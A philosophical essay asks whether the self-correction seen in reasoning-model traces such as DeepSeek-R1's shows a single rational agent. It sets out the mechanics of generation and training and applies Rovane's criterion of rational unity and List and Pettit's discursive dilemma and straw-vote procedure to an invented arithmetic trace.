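# Self-correction in reasoning models as evidence of a single rational agent

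## Reasoning traces and the question they raise

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. A reasoning trace is the working that such a model writes for one problem, from the first word to the final answer. Partway through a trace, the model usually withdraws, rechecks or replaces a step. These passages are called revisions, self-correction or backtracking. They usually open with a word such as "wait" or "actually", though a model can also revise without such a word or write one without revising.

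In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its announcement of o1, OpenAI wrote that through reinforcement learning the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". Philosophers connect correcting one's own mistakes with being a single agent. Carol Rovane, and Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold in different ways that a collection of parts forms one agent only if it meets demands of overall consistency. A great many parts produce a reasoning trace. Before asking whether its revisions show that those parts meet such a demand, one needs to know what the parts are and what passes between them.

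### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network runs once from its bottom layer to its top layer. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the probability of the next token, given every token so far, as P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, so a long trace takes tens of thousands of passes. One pass per token is a slight simplification. During training, DeepSeek generated traces faster by using an extra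 component to draft tokens ahead for the main network to check, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Even then, each token depends on all the tokens before it.

Each pass reuses results from earlier passes through an operation called attention. At each layer, the pass computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for its own position in the text. It compares its query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software keeps them in memory and each new pass only adds its own. Kwon and colleagues calculate that this storage takes about 800 kilobytes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and *vToken* (2026) puts the total at more than 25 gigabytes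 for a model of that size once the text is 32,000 tokens long.

A later pass therefore has two sources of information, the text and the stored results. The stored results are far larger, but the software could discard them and rebuild them from the text alone. They also carry information only upward through the network. A pass reads at its tenth layer what earlier passes stored at their tenth layer, so anything an earlier pass computed near the top can reach the lower layers of a later pass only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues from this that a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory on tasks with enough sequential steps. In a long piece of reasoning, then, the trace is a large part of what connects one pass with another.

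The model cannot take back a token in this procedure. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state at each step as the question plus the output so far, and the next state as that text plus one more token. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) notes that once the model has emitted a token, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". A practical reason for this is that the stored results at each position depend on all the tokens before it, so if a token in the middle of the text changed, the software would have to recompute everything after it. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) proves that adding a token and backspacing from the end are the only actions that avoid this recomputation, and it gives a language model a backspace.

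So the lack of deletion is a design choice, and a few research models can revise what they have already written. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many rounds. Diab's models, which are tiny by current standards at 100 and 300 million parameters, write with a cursor that can insert, move and delete. Diab trained them on texts with planted wrong tokens, each deleted immediately after it appeared. After training, the models deleted a repeated token that had just been typed with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87 and a correct one with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04, though they rarely caught a wrong word that looked plausible. Even Diab's models still read the history of their own actions, which includes both the deleted token and its deletion.

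In DeepSeek-R1 and other standard models, a revision can only come after the text it revises. The following trace is invented, and is shorter and tidier than most real ones. The problem is to find a whole number n between 13 and 20 that is divisible by both 2 and 3.

> n has to be divisible by 2 and by 3, so n is a multiple of 6. It also has to lie between 13 and 20. Counting up from 12, the next one is 15, so n = 15. Wait, 15 is odd. A multiple of 6 can't be odd. I went up by 3 there instead of 6. Going back to 12 and adding 6 gives n = 18.

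Read as a finished document, this trace contradicts itself, because it still contains both the statement that n is a multiple of 6 and the statement that n = 15. Nothing in the model deletes the 15, and the results stored for it stay available to every later pass. If the 15 has lost its force, that is only because later passes process it together with the words that follow it. "15 is odd" is true on its own, and it becomes an objection only when combined with the first sentence, which other passes wrote. The passes that produced "Wait, 15 is odd" had access to both statements, but the text alone cannot show whether they produced it because of the conflict. A model that habitually writes "wait" after any provisional answer might have written the word anyway and only then found something to object to.

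Real traces are less direct than the invented one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which R1 has to add 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. It reaches the right answer, 3, almost at once, then goes back over the wording three times ("Wait", "hold on", "Alternatively") and gets 3 each time. In another trace, R1 has to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. Its first attempt gives the correct answer, 720. A second approach gives 240, and R1 tries to work out which is right. Many rounds later it gets 240 again, and then 480. Unlike in the invented trace, R1 can revise its work when there is no error to find, and without reaching a better answer.

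### Outcome reward

Part of the reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update to the network's weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this procedure for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1 whose sudden increase in its use of the word "wait" its developers called an "aha moment". The model wrote sixteen outputs for each question. A rule-based checker rewarded correct outputs, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to outputs that put the working and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of the working. A reward like the checker's, which depends only on whether the final answer is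 right, is called an outcome reward.

The training software then scores each of the sixteen outputs by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen outputs are right and all sixteen keep to the format, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an output receives the score of the whole output, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the update raises the probability of both good and bad steps in the four successful traces.

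Under this scheme, the invented trace gets the same reward as one that went straight to 18, because both end in 18. The reward applies to the mistaken "n = 15" as much as to the "Wait". A trace that wrote n = 15, never mentioned it again and then answered 18 would also get the same reward. Consistency is therefore rewarded only to the extent that consistent traces end in right answers more often than inconsistent ones. On hard problems they probably do, since an unnoticed contradiction will tend to lead to a wrong answer, and training should then favour passages that catch contradictions. But it will also favour any other writing habit that correlates with right answers.

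R1 itself, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, went through further training stages, including fine-tuning on worked examples and scoring by other models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because R1-Zero had tended to mix languages, DeepSeek also added a "language consistency reward". It measures the share of words in the target language, not whether the statements agree with each other. OpenAI has not published a comparable description of how it trained o1.

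### Which traces outsiders can read

Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss models can see their full reasoning traces, because both companies released the weights. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI says the raw reasoning is meant for analysis and safety research by people who run the models. It advises them not to show this reasoning to end users, and says it does not provide raw reasoning for the models it hosts itself.

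Outsiders mostly get summaries of the reasoning of o-series models and their successors. OpenAI published sample traces from o1-preview when it announced o1. In February 2025 it began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, but only after processing. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the model reviews the raw text, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. According to OpenAI's guide, which by June 2026 was written around GPT-5.5, the company still withheld the raw reasoning tokens and offered a summary to developers who asked for one. Developers can also carry the reasoning over from one request to the next in encrypted form.

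A summary of a reasoning trace is poor evidence for studying revision. It can merge a false start and its repair into one smooth account, or leave both out, and little can be inferred about the original from how often "wait" occurs in the summary. Experiments that need the wording of the trace, or access to the network's internal state, therefore have to use open models, and their results may not carry over to closed ones. When Marjanović and colleagues compared R1 with two later open models on mathematics, Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoned very differently. R1 is therefore an uncertain guide to OpenAI's open models, and even more uncertain for its closed ones.

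### The candidate agent and two readings of its revisions

The most plausible candidate for a single agent is the sequence of forward passes behind one reasoning trace, and the evidence offered for its unity is that it corrects itself. Each pass in the sequence takes the trace's earlier text as input. The network's weights, which people usually mean by "the model", are a less plausible candidate because they can produce sixteen answers to one question, some of them 15 and some of them 18. No pass behind one answer takes the other answers as input, so nothing has to reconcile them. A trace also has a fairly clear end. According to OpenAI, its systems discard the reasoning tokens between turns and keep only the questions and answers, although developers can pass the reasoning along when the model is partway through using a tool.

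The evidence gives some support to the idea of a single agent. If one person thinks that n is a multiple of 6 and another thinks that n is 15, neither has to change their mind, but a person who believes both has a contradiction to resolve. The passes that wrote the second half of the invented trace treated the two statements as a single person would, as a contradiction that had to be resolved before the work could continue.

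On one reading, the self-correction is what it appears to be. The passes together are committed to consistency, so a conflict anywhere in the trace counts against the whole trace, and the system revises to meet that commitment. On the other reading, revision is a learned manner of writing. DeepSeek reports that the web pages and books used to train R1's base model contained a significant volume of text that works through problems step by step. Later stages of training added curated examples, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like patterns may owe much to that curation. A model trained this way could produce "Wait, 15 is odd" because similar text often has such a line at about that point.

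If the passes are committed to consistency, revisions should appear where something has gone wrong, and the model's later conclusions should depend on them. If the revisions are only a style of writing, they could appear in the usual places whether or not there was anything to fix.

But the readings may be compatible. A schoolchild who checks her sums because a teacher kept marking down wrong answers has a trained habit, and she learned the phrases that go with it from other people. Few would conclude that she doesn't care whether her sums are right. Whether something similar is true of a sequence of forward passes depends on what a commitment to consistency requires of the individual passes that supposedly share it.

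## Rovane's criterion of one agent

Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, came to this question from the problem of personal identity, which asks what makes someone one and the same person. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1998) follows John Locke in separating persons from human beings. Locke thought that a single consciousness makes a person one. Rovane replaces consciousness with a commitment to achieving overall rational unity, which roughly means making everything one thinks coherent. This commitment could cover the thoughts of several human beings, or only some of the thoughts of one. Rovane therefore accepts that a group could literally be one person, and that one human being could contain several persons. In her later papers, she mostly writes about agents rather than persons.

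### From persons to points of view

The argument starts from an ethical premise that Kantians and egoists are both supposed to accept. Persons can influence one another through reasons, without force or trickery. When they argue, criticise and make promises, they engage one another's points of view. To convince a colleague that her sum is wrong, for example, one points to something she already accepts and lets her draw the conclusion.

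Under Rovane's criterion, an agent must have a deliberative point of view, which consists of the thoughts it takes into account together when it decides what to do. *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane, 2014) distinguishes this from the stream of someone's conscious experience and from the bodily position from which an animal perceives and moves, both of which a child acquires in normal development. Rovane argues that a single consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a deliberative point of view, so we can apply her criterion to a language model without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

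The argument next needs an account of what binds a set of thoughts into one such point of view. An individual agent recognises the requirements of rationality and is committed to meeting them. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) holds that the converse is also true, so that wherever there is a commitment to meeting those requirements, there is an individual agent. An agent is then just a body of "intentional episodes", her term for thinkings and doings, that stand in the right relations. She argues that a soul or a self would add nothing, because it could hold the commitment only through thoughts that recognise one another as belonging together. Most of the argument depends on the converse claim, which a reader who believes that an agent needs a living body will reject.

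Bayne (2000) doubts the ethical premise in *The Bounds of Agency*, a review of the book. Bayne points out that things can matter to a being because it feels them, as a kick matters to a dog, so the premise does not single out rational points of view. This objection is about which beings count morally, so it weakens Rovane's account of what makes a reasoning agent a single agent less. Bayne largely agrees with her emphasis on the capacity to engage other agents.

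If a commitment is enough to make an agent, the boundaries of an agent can fall in different places. Many adults unify their thoughts across a whole life, for the sake of a career or a family. To illustrate smaller agents, Rovane describes a pupil who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She may deliberate from one point of view at home and from another at school. Rovane's main example of a larger agent is her own department.

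### What rational unity demands

Rovane names three requirements. Consistency requires an agent to resolve conflicts among its beliefs. Closure requires it to accept what its attitudes imply. Transitivity requires it to rank its options and values so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. All three serve what Rovane (2004), in *Rationality and persons*, describes as a single overarching requirement to achieve overall rational unity. An agent that met this requirement would judge what it would be best to do in light of everything it thinks, and would act on that judgment.

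The Columbia philosophy department had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some of the faculty wanted two foreign languages, others wanted a serious logic requirement, and Rovane wanted no standard requirement except the dissertation. If they had voted on each proposal separately, the resulting requirements might have been incoherent, and the department could have explained them to a student only by citing the vote. Rovane describes a different procedure, in which the members pool every consideration anyone thinks relevant and work out together what those considerations support as a whole. A reason the department accepts on one point then applies elsewhere. If a language requirement is useless without a high level of proficiency, the department has to ask whether the same is true of logic.

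In such a meeting, Rovane reasons from considerations that she would set aside if the decision were hers alone. She concludes that this part of her thinking belongs to the department's point of view and literally isn't hers. Her argument requires only that such a case be possible, and she accepts that no group agent may ever have existed.

Rovane writes that rational unity is "never a metaphysical given but always a product of effort and will". Human beings have a body, a brain and a capacity to deliberate by nature. An infant is at first what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that simply follows the desires of the moment. The child starts to become an agent when it takes on a project that a passing impulse could spoil, such as saving money for a purchase or training for a sport.

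Rovane holds that the first acts of taking several considerations into account together already begin to form an agent's point of view. Although effort seems to need someone to make it, these acts require only a capacity, not an earlier agent to exercise it. Nobody therefore has to find an agent that existed before a reasoning trace began. But running all the forward passes on one network doesn't make them one agent either, just as having a single brain doesn't guarantee a single agent in humans.

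Unifying also requires a reason. Rovane finds that reason in unifying projects, her term for aims that an agent can achieve only by coordinating many thoughts and actions. During the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them not to arrive with conclusions they meant to defend, because the work depended on finding out what their combined results meant. The project gave the scientists a reason to think as one only on questions about the bomb.

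### Commitment, achievement and disposition

Agents seldom achieve this unity. They hold contradictory beliefs, act without deliberating and go against their own best judgment. Rovane's criterion allows for these failures because it requires only the commitment. An agent has the commitment as long as it thinks it ought to meet the requirements and treats its failures as reasons to criticize itself. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has been inconsistent, but the promises alone don't show whether he cares about consistency. How he responds when he discovers the conflict is better evidence. Similarly, a contradiction in a reasoning trace doesn't show that the trace lacks a single point of view. Whether a revision follows is more informative.

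Rovane also distinguishes commitments from dispositions, which are only tendencies to behave in certain ways. A commitment sets a standard that its holder can recognize it has failed to meet. She therefore rejects functionalist accounts of agency, which define mental states by their causal roles.

A higher-order disposition that keeps other dispositions in check is not a commitment unless it is also open to criticism in light of everything else the agent thinks. Rovane uses an example from her own life to answer the objection that a commitment is just such a disposition. She has never wanted to attend political rallies, but she has sometimes wished that she had a desire to attend and that it would get her to go. This wish looks like a commitment that she fails to honour. But she also thinks that rallies are only one worthwhile form of political activity, that she dislikes crowds, and that,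 other things being equal, it is better to choose activities one doesn't dislike. Considering all of this, she concludes that she ought not to go and that the wish itself deserves the criticism.

A mechanism that wrote "wait" at every apparent contradiction would be this kind of policing tendency. Its objections would count as part of a commitment only if they were also open to correction. DeepSeek-R1's first answer to the round-table problem was right, and its doubt about that answer was mistaken. An agent committed to rational unity would have to be as willing to give up the doubt as the answer.

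This distinction makes the commitment hard to test for. Experimenters can observe what a model writes and what happens inside the network, but both are causal facts. If commitments are more than causal tendencies, this evidence could not strictly prove that a model has one. The same holds for people, and in their case Rovane relies on an observable sign, which is whether an agent is prepared to criticise itself. A functionalist will say that this preparedness is one more disposition. Rovane concedes that her argument may not convince everyone, and asks only that a reduction account for everything she describes. Both sides can then look for the same evidence, even if they disagree about what it is evidence of. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse looks for something similar in AI, a unified standpoint from which a subject judges how things are under norms of truth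 and value and revises its judgments in the light of reasons.

### How far "overall" reaches

Rovane uses "overall" to mean all of the agent's own commitments and nothing else. Rationality doesn't require an agent to consider matters on which it has no view. It also doesn't require the agent to consider what others think, unless its own commitments give it a reason to. Bayne quotes a passage from the book in which Rovane says that she ought to resolve the contradictions within her own point of view, but "need not resolve all of my disagreements with you".

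Two contradictory statements are a rational failing only if they belong to the same point of view. Rovane calls relations within one point of view intra-personal and those between different points of view inter-personal. If you and I disagree, I can try to persuade you, but I can't deliberate from your belief while it remains only yours. Rovane argues that as soon as I use it as a premise, I have taken on a commitment of my own.

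"Overall" also rules out piecemeal repair. A system that corrected arithmetic slips but ignored every other kind of conflict would be consistent in places without aiming at unity. A defender of the system could reply that the ignored conflicts lie between different points of view and so need no resolution. Bayne's objection applies to this reply. On Rovane's account, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account, and I ought to take it into account if it is mine, which is circular. Her later papers suggest a way out, since the project determines which thoughts belong together. That works only if one can identify the project without first looking at which conflicts get resolved, as one can with a doctoral programme or a mathematics problem. Everything in a trace about the value of n bears on finding n, so nobody could excuse two conflicting statements about n as the views of two agents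 with separate concerns.

### Deliberating and voting

Rovane wrote both later papers partly against Christian List and Philip Pettit, who also believe that a group can be an agent in its own right. They begin with procedures such as voting, show that these can make a group irrational even when all its members are rational, and then look for constraints that repair the procedures. Rovane finds this approach peculiar. She would begin with what rationality requires of any agent and then ask whether a group can meet those requirements. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently next time, so their votes alone do nothing to keep the group's decisions consistent. The group could attach a rationale to each option on the ballot, but for that rationale to bind later decisions, the group has to respond to it as a reason, which means it is deliberating.

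Rovane also criticizes how List and Pettit treat a group's members. They regard human beings as natural persons, who remain whole agents whatever groups they join. In a footnote they call it "little short of comic" to suggest that each of us is an arena for several identities with autonomous voices. Rovane thinks their own view should have led them to this conclusion. Once they accept that rational unity can extend across several human lives, she argues, they have no ground for insisting that each of those lives must also be a single rational unity.

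Her contrast between voting and deliberating fits two ways of using a reasoning model. If software collected sixteen answers to the problem about n and returned the most common one, that would be a vote, and the count would be the only reason for the result. The forward passes behind a single trace are in a position more like that of Oppenheimer's scientists, because each pass receives everything the earlier ones produced. They communicate through written words, as the members of a department do, and Rovane holds that needing language does not make a group less unified. But access to the same considerations only makes deliberation possible, since the scientists could have attended every joint meeting and still ignored each other's results.

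### The correction of n = 15

To apply the criterion to the invented trace, we must first decide which parts of it are intentional episodes. A single forward pass produces only one token, such as "of" or "6", which is too little to believe or doubt. The trace's statements are better candidates, and each takes several forward passes to write.

Suppose the statements in the trace do belong to one point of view. "A multiple of 6 can't be odd" then draws out an implication of the opening statement that n is a multiple of 6, as closure requires. Combined with "15 is odd", it conflicts with n = 15. Dropping the 15 resolves the conflict, as consistency requires. Dropping the claim about multiples of 6 would also have removed the contradiction, but that claim follows from the problem, while the 15 came from a slip in counting. "I went up by 3 there instead of 6" has the form of self-criticism, since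 it identifies the failure and compares it with what the working should have been. The trace then returns to the project and reaches 18. Transitivity doesn't apply because the problem involves no ranking.

If instead a stranger had written the first half and an editor had taken over at "Wait", the editor might have written almost the same words. But the 15 would never have been her belief, so in rejecting it she would be correcting someone else. The "I" in "I went up by 3" doesn't show which description is right, because a model trained on worked solutions would write "I" in either case.

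On Rovane's account, however, whether the editor and the stranger are one agent depends on how the later statements relate to the earlier ones, not on any further fact about authorship. If the editor reasons from the stranger's premises and answers for his mistakes as her own, and he wrote his half for her to continue in that way, then they have formed one point of view, as the members of the department did.

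The wording of the trace is only partial evidence of this, because it doesn't show whether the conflict prompted the "Wait". The model may also have let other contradictions stand, and "overall" unity concerns those as much as the one it repaired. And because Rovane distinguishes commitments from dispositions, even a model that caught every conflict might do so without holding itself to any standard.

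### Separate agents inside a unified one

Rovane also draws a more controversial conclusion, that agents who become fully unified stop being separate agents. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs argues against it using a couple, Alfie and Bettie, adapted from an example in Rovane's book. Neural implants connect their brains, so each automatically has the gist of the other's evidence and can directly revise the other's beliefs and move the other's body. They have also bound themselves to treat each other's interests and promises as their own. In the example, Bettie concludes that they don't need bread, Alfie's assessment corrects this belief, and Bettie's resulting decision moves Alfie's legs towards the bread aisle.

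Roelofs agrees that Alfie and Bettie would make up one agent, but argues that both would still exist. The relations that hold a point of view together come in degrees. Signals would probably still travel faster and more reliably within each brain than between the two, so each brain would contain a more tightly connected cluster of thoughts. If Alfie is hasty and Bettie careful, the clusters will sometimes reach different conclusions, and treating each as an agent helps to explain the conflict. Roelofs considers it only a convention of speech to refuse the word "agent" to anything inside a larger agent. Roelofs also considers a reply on Rovane's behalf, that the concept of an agent is for picking out beings one can address, and nobody could address Alfie without involving Bettie. Roelofs responds that the concept is also for explaining behaviour.

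Rovane answers that an individual agent by definition has a kind of unity that excludes several viewpoints. When people achieve rational unity together, the point of view they form contains no separate viewpoints. They may also keep other points of view, but these consist of other thoughts and serve other projects. Rovane's research, for example, is a separate project from her department's business. She allows one possible exception, modelled on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will. If a political community exists only to secure the life and liberty of its citizens, each citizen can pursue the community's end as a means to their own, and so can remain a whole agent while helping to form a larger one. She isn't certain that such a community is possible.

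By Rovane's criterion, Alfie would be a separate agent only if he had his own commitment to unity, narrower in scope than the one he shares with Bettie. The tight connections within his brain would not be enough. Roelofs may still be right that explanation sometimes needs smaller units than Rovane's. But the dispute is about whether the parts are also agents, and both sides can agree that the whole is an agent.

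The outcome therefore matters less for a reasoning trace. A forward pass on its own doesn't weigh considerations or criticise itself, so it is hardly an agent that unity could dissolve. Longer stretches of a trace are more plausible candidates. Roelofs could treat each of the two conflicting approaches to the round-table problem as a small point of view within a larger one. Rovane would have to say either that one agent was in conflict with itself or that two agents disagreed. R1 kept trying to settle the conflict, which suggests one agent, since two agents could have left it unresolved.

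## List and Pettit's committee that revises its judgments

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start with three conditions that any system must meet to count as an agent, whether it is an animal, a robot or a company. It must have representations, which are states that depict its surroundings. It must have goals, which are states that specify how those surroundings should be. And it must act on its representations to bring its surroundings into line with its goals. Their example is a small robot that keeps the bottles on a table upright. When it scans the table and detects a bottle on its side, it rolls to the bottle, grasps it and lifts it upright.

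Doing this once isn't enough, because an agent has to pursue its goals across varied circumstances. The robot can handle bottles of different sizes at different distances. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, denies that a sunflower is an agent, because turning towards the sun takes so little adjustment. He also denies that strangers on a beach become a group agent when they form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do in different situations.

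These conditions require some rationality. We attribute beliefs and goals to a system to explain and predict its behaviour, and this works only if the system mostly acts as those beliefs and goals make reasonable. Its attitudes should fit the evidence, fit one another and lead to matching actions. Suppose the robot represented the same bottle both as upright and as lying down. Its goal would then require it both to leave the bottle alone and to lift it, and even an observer who knew all its representations couldn't predict which it would do. The robot is still an agent if poor light occasionally misleads it or if it occasionally knocks a bottle off the table, as long as it is reliable in normal conditions.

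A group also has to be consistent over time. Pettit says that a group that kept going back on its decisions "will not be an effective or credible promoter of its assumed purpose" (quoted in Szigeti 2014, *Why Change the Subject?*, a critique of the idea that groups reason).

### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose a university committee of three is deciding whether to give a colleague tenure. The rules require only good research (p) and good teaching (q). The members vote on each requirement and on whether the candidate meets both.

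| Member | Good research (p) | Good teaching (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every member's row is consistent, but the committee holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the research is good, that the teaching is good, and that the candidate does not meet both requirements. Each majority consists of a different pair of people, so no member holds all three contradictory views. Pettit named this pattern the discursive dilemma. Szigeti's version adds a third requirement, service to the university, and each member finds the candidate lacking in a different one. All three vote against tenure, although the candidate passes every requirement by two votes to one.

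List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that turn the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and imposed these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of judgments that consistent members might hold.
- Every member counts equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
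- The rule treats every proposition alike. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for each one.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent. The group accepts either each proposition on the agenda or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from its judgments.

If the agenda contains two propositions and their conjunction, no rule meets all of these conditions. The committee in the table shows why for a group of three. Since the rule counts members equally and treats propositions alike, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. The propositions "p", "q" and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to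 accept their negations, "not p", "not q" and "both p and q", which are also inconsistent.

A group can therefore guarantee consistency only by giving up one of its other requirements. It could let one member decide everything or leave some questions open. The best-known solution gives up the equal treatment of propositions. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee votes only on research and teaching and derives its decision from the results, so it awards tenure. Szigeti, drawing partly on List and Pettit's discussion, describes several drawbacks. The procedure can commit the group to a conclusion that the available evidence counts against. If all the questions come up at once, the choice of premises is arbitrary. Whoever sets the agenda can also manipulate the outcome.

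### The straw vote

In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit describes the straw-vote procedure, which doesn't fix in advance which judgment the group must revise. Szigeti reproduces its ten steps. The group votes on each issue as it comes up and records the results. After each vote, the members check whether the new judgment is consistent with the record. If it isn't, they can reverse it or any of the earlier judgments it conflicts with. They vote on which one it would be best to revise, then vote again on that proposition.

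If the second vote reverses the old judgment, the group endorses the new one. If not, the members go back to the candidates and try again. When there is no prospect of success, they try to isolate the inconsistency so that it doesn't affect other decisions. If the matter is too important to the group's aims to be isolated, the group has to declare defeat on it, and perhaps disband.

Suppose the tenure committee approved the candidate's research and teaching at earlier meetings and has now voted against tenure. The members notice the conflict and decide that the judgment on teaching is the best one to reconsider. B and C had voted that the teaching was good. If C changes her vote on teaching, the committee holds that the research is good, the teaching is not, and the candidate doesn't meet both requirements, which is consistent. Reversing the tenure vote instead would have required A or B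 to vote for a candidate they believed failed a requirement.

C might change her vote because a second look has convinced her that the teaching is weak. Or she might still think it is good and change her vote only because the committee needs a coherent position. In that case, two of the three members would privately approve of the teaching while the committee did not. Pettit holds that a group that manages its judgments in this way has a mind of its own.

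### Rationality and reasoning

Pettit's 2007 paper also distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A pigeon can be rational in that its beliefs mostly fit its surroundings and each other, and it acts on them. Evolution and learning have made it rational without its needing to notice that it is. Reasoning is something an agent does intentionally to make itself more rational. The agent asks whether the propositions it accepts are consistent and adjusts its attitudes accordingly.

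To do this, an agent needs beliefs about propositions as well as beliefs about the world. C's belief that the teaching is good is about the world, while her belief that the committee's three judgments can't all be true is about the judgments. Pettit thinks that language makes beliefs about propositions possible, because someone who has put a thought into a sentence can examine the thought.

Individual animals get most of their rationality from their design. Pettit uses the impossibility result to argue that groups usually can't do the same, because no rule for combining votes guarantees consistency under conditions that most groups would want to keep. To stay consistent, a group has to monitor and correct its own judgments, which requires it to reason.

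Szigeti sets out this argument in order to reject it. It holds that some groups differ from thermostats and pigeons because they recognise that the requirements of rationality apply to them and can make sure they comply. A thermostat also works by feedback, but its feedback concerns the temperature of a room, whereas the committee's concerns its own judgments. This difference isn't enough by itself, because an engineer could build a thermostat with several sensors and a circuit that shuts off any sensor whose reading disagrees with the rest. The device would monitor and restore its own consistency without recognising any requirement. The argument therefore depends on recognition, which the members supply in the committee's case.

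Szigeti objects that if C changes her vote for the committee's sake, she acts on a reason of her own, which she has because she belongs to the committee and cares about its aims. Szigeti calls such reasons group-regarding and argues that they are enough to explain how the committee stays consistent. Pettit accepts that individuals do everything a group does. If so, a reason that guides what the group does must be a reason for some individual. Szigeti concludes that groups can be rational or irrational, but that only their members reason. Other critics object that a group would already have to be an agent to unify itself.

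Szigeti also imagines a committee whose members learn that its inconsistency causes moral harm, take the straw vote, and all refuse to change their views. He thinks we should blame the members, either equally or according to how good their reasons were, and not a further agent composed of them. Pettit could reply that C's reason makes sense only in relation to the committee's record, which is not the record of any one member's opinions. But Szigeti can accept this, because a person can have a reason that concerns a group. His account explains more simply who notices the contradiction, but it works only for groups whose members can reason.

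### The committee and the trace

The straw vote is List and Pettit's closest parallel to a revision in a reasoning trace. In the invented trace about n, the text so far is the record. It includes the claims that n is a multiple of 6 and that n = 15, much as the committee's record includes its judgments on research and teaching. "Wait, 15 is odd. A multiple of 6 can't be odd" corresponds to the check that finds the conflict and reports it to the members. The trace then replaces n = 15 with a new verdict, n = 18, and keeps the claim that n is a multiple of 6. The committee would choose what to revise by voting.

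The committee's rules require a check after every vote, so anyone who knows them can tell why it reopened the question of teaching. A model has no such rule when it writes a trace. DeepSeek-R1's work on the round-table problem resembles a committee that keeps going back to its list of judgments it might reverse. But a committee can eventually give up, while a model normally has to give an answer.

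The wording of the trace is also weak evidence of reasoning in Pettit's sense. Only "I went up by 3 there instead of 6" is about how the calculation was done, and the rest is about numbers. But people also talk this way when they correct their sums, so this is only a weak objection to counting the trace as reasoning.

The parallel fails when it comes to the votes. A, B and C each have an opinion about the candidate's research, and the committee has to combine them. A forward pass produces too little to count as an opinion about whether n = 15. A trace therefore has no separate judgments to combine, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it and can't show that it needs revision to be consistent. The result would apply to software that collected several traces and took the majority answer to each of several connected questions.

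But the table can also describe a single model's uncertainty. Suppose a model considers the three rows equally likely to be correct. It then gives p and q a probability of 2/3 each, and "p and q" a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are coherent, but if the model wrote down the more likely answer to each question separately, it would contradict itself just as the committee did. In a trace, though, each pass takes the earlier statements into account. Once the trace contains both p and q, only C's row fits, and a model that updated its probabilities correctly would go on to write "p and q".

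Earlier statements in a trace therefore work rather like premises in the premise-based procedure, and they have a similar drawback in that a mistaken statement can make later ones wrong too. For example, a model that has wrongly written n = 15 may then answer 15. Revision can avoid this because it leaves the earlier statement open to reversal, as in the straw vote.

Szigeti's objection also applies differently to a trace because a trace has no voters. He can credit the committee's consistency to the reasoning of its members, but a trace's consistency cannot be credited to the reasoning of individual passes, because a pass has no beliefs that it could give up for the sake of the others. If anything reasons in a trace, it must be something larger than a pass, but perhaps nothing does. We know that someone on the committee noticed the contradiction and disagree only about whether to credit the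 group as well, whereas we do not know whether anything noticed a contradiction in the trace.

List and Pettit's account doesn't require an agent's parts to be agents. Pettit describes a living body as an organic agent. Its cells have no attitudes, but through their interactions the body perceives and responds in ways that let us attribute attitudes to it. Unlike cells, people who form a group agent have to go along knowingly with the parts they play. A sequence of forward passes is more like the body than the committee in this respect, so its lack of members doesn't rule it out as an agent.

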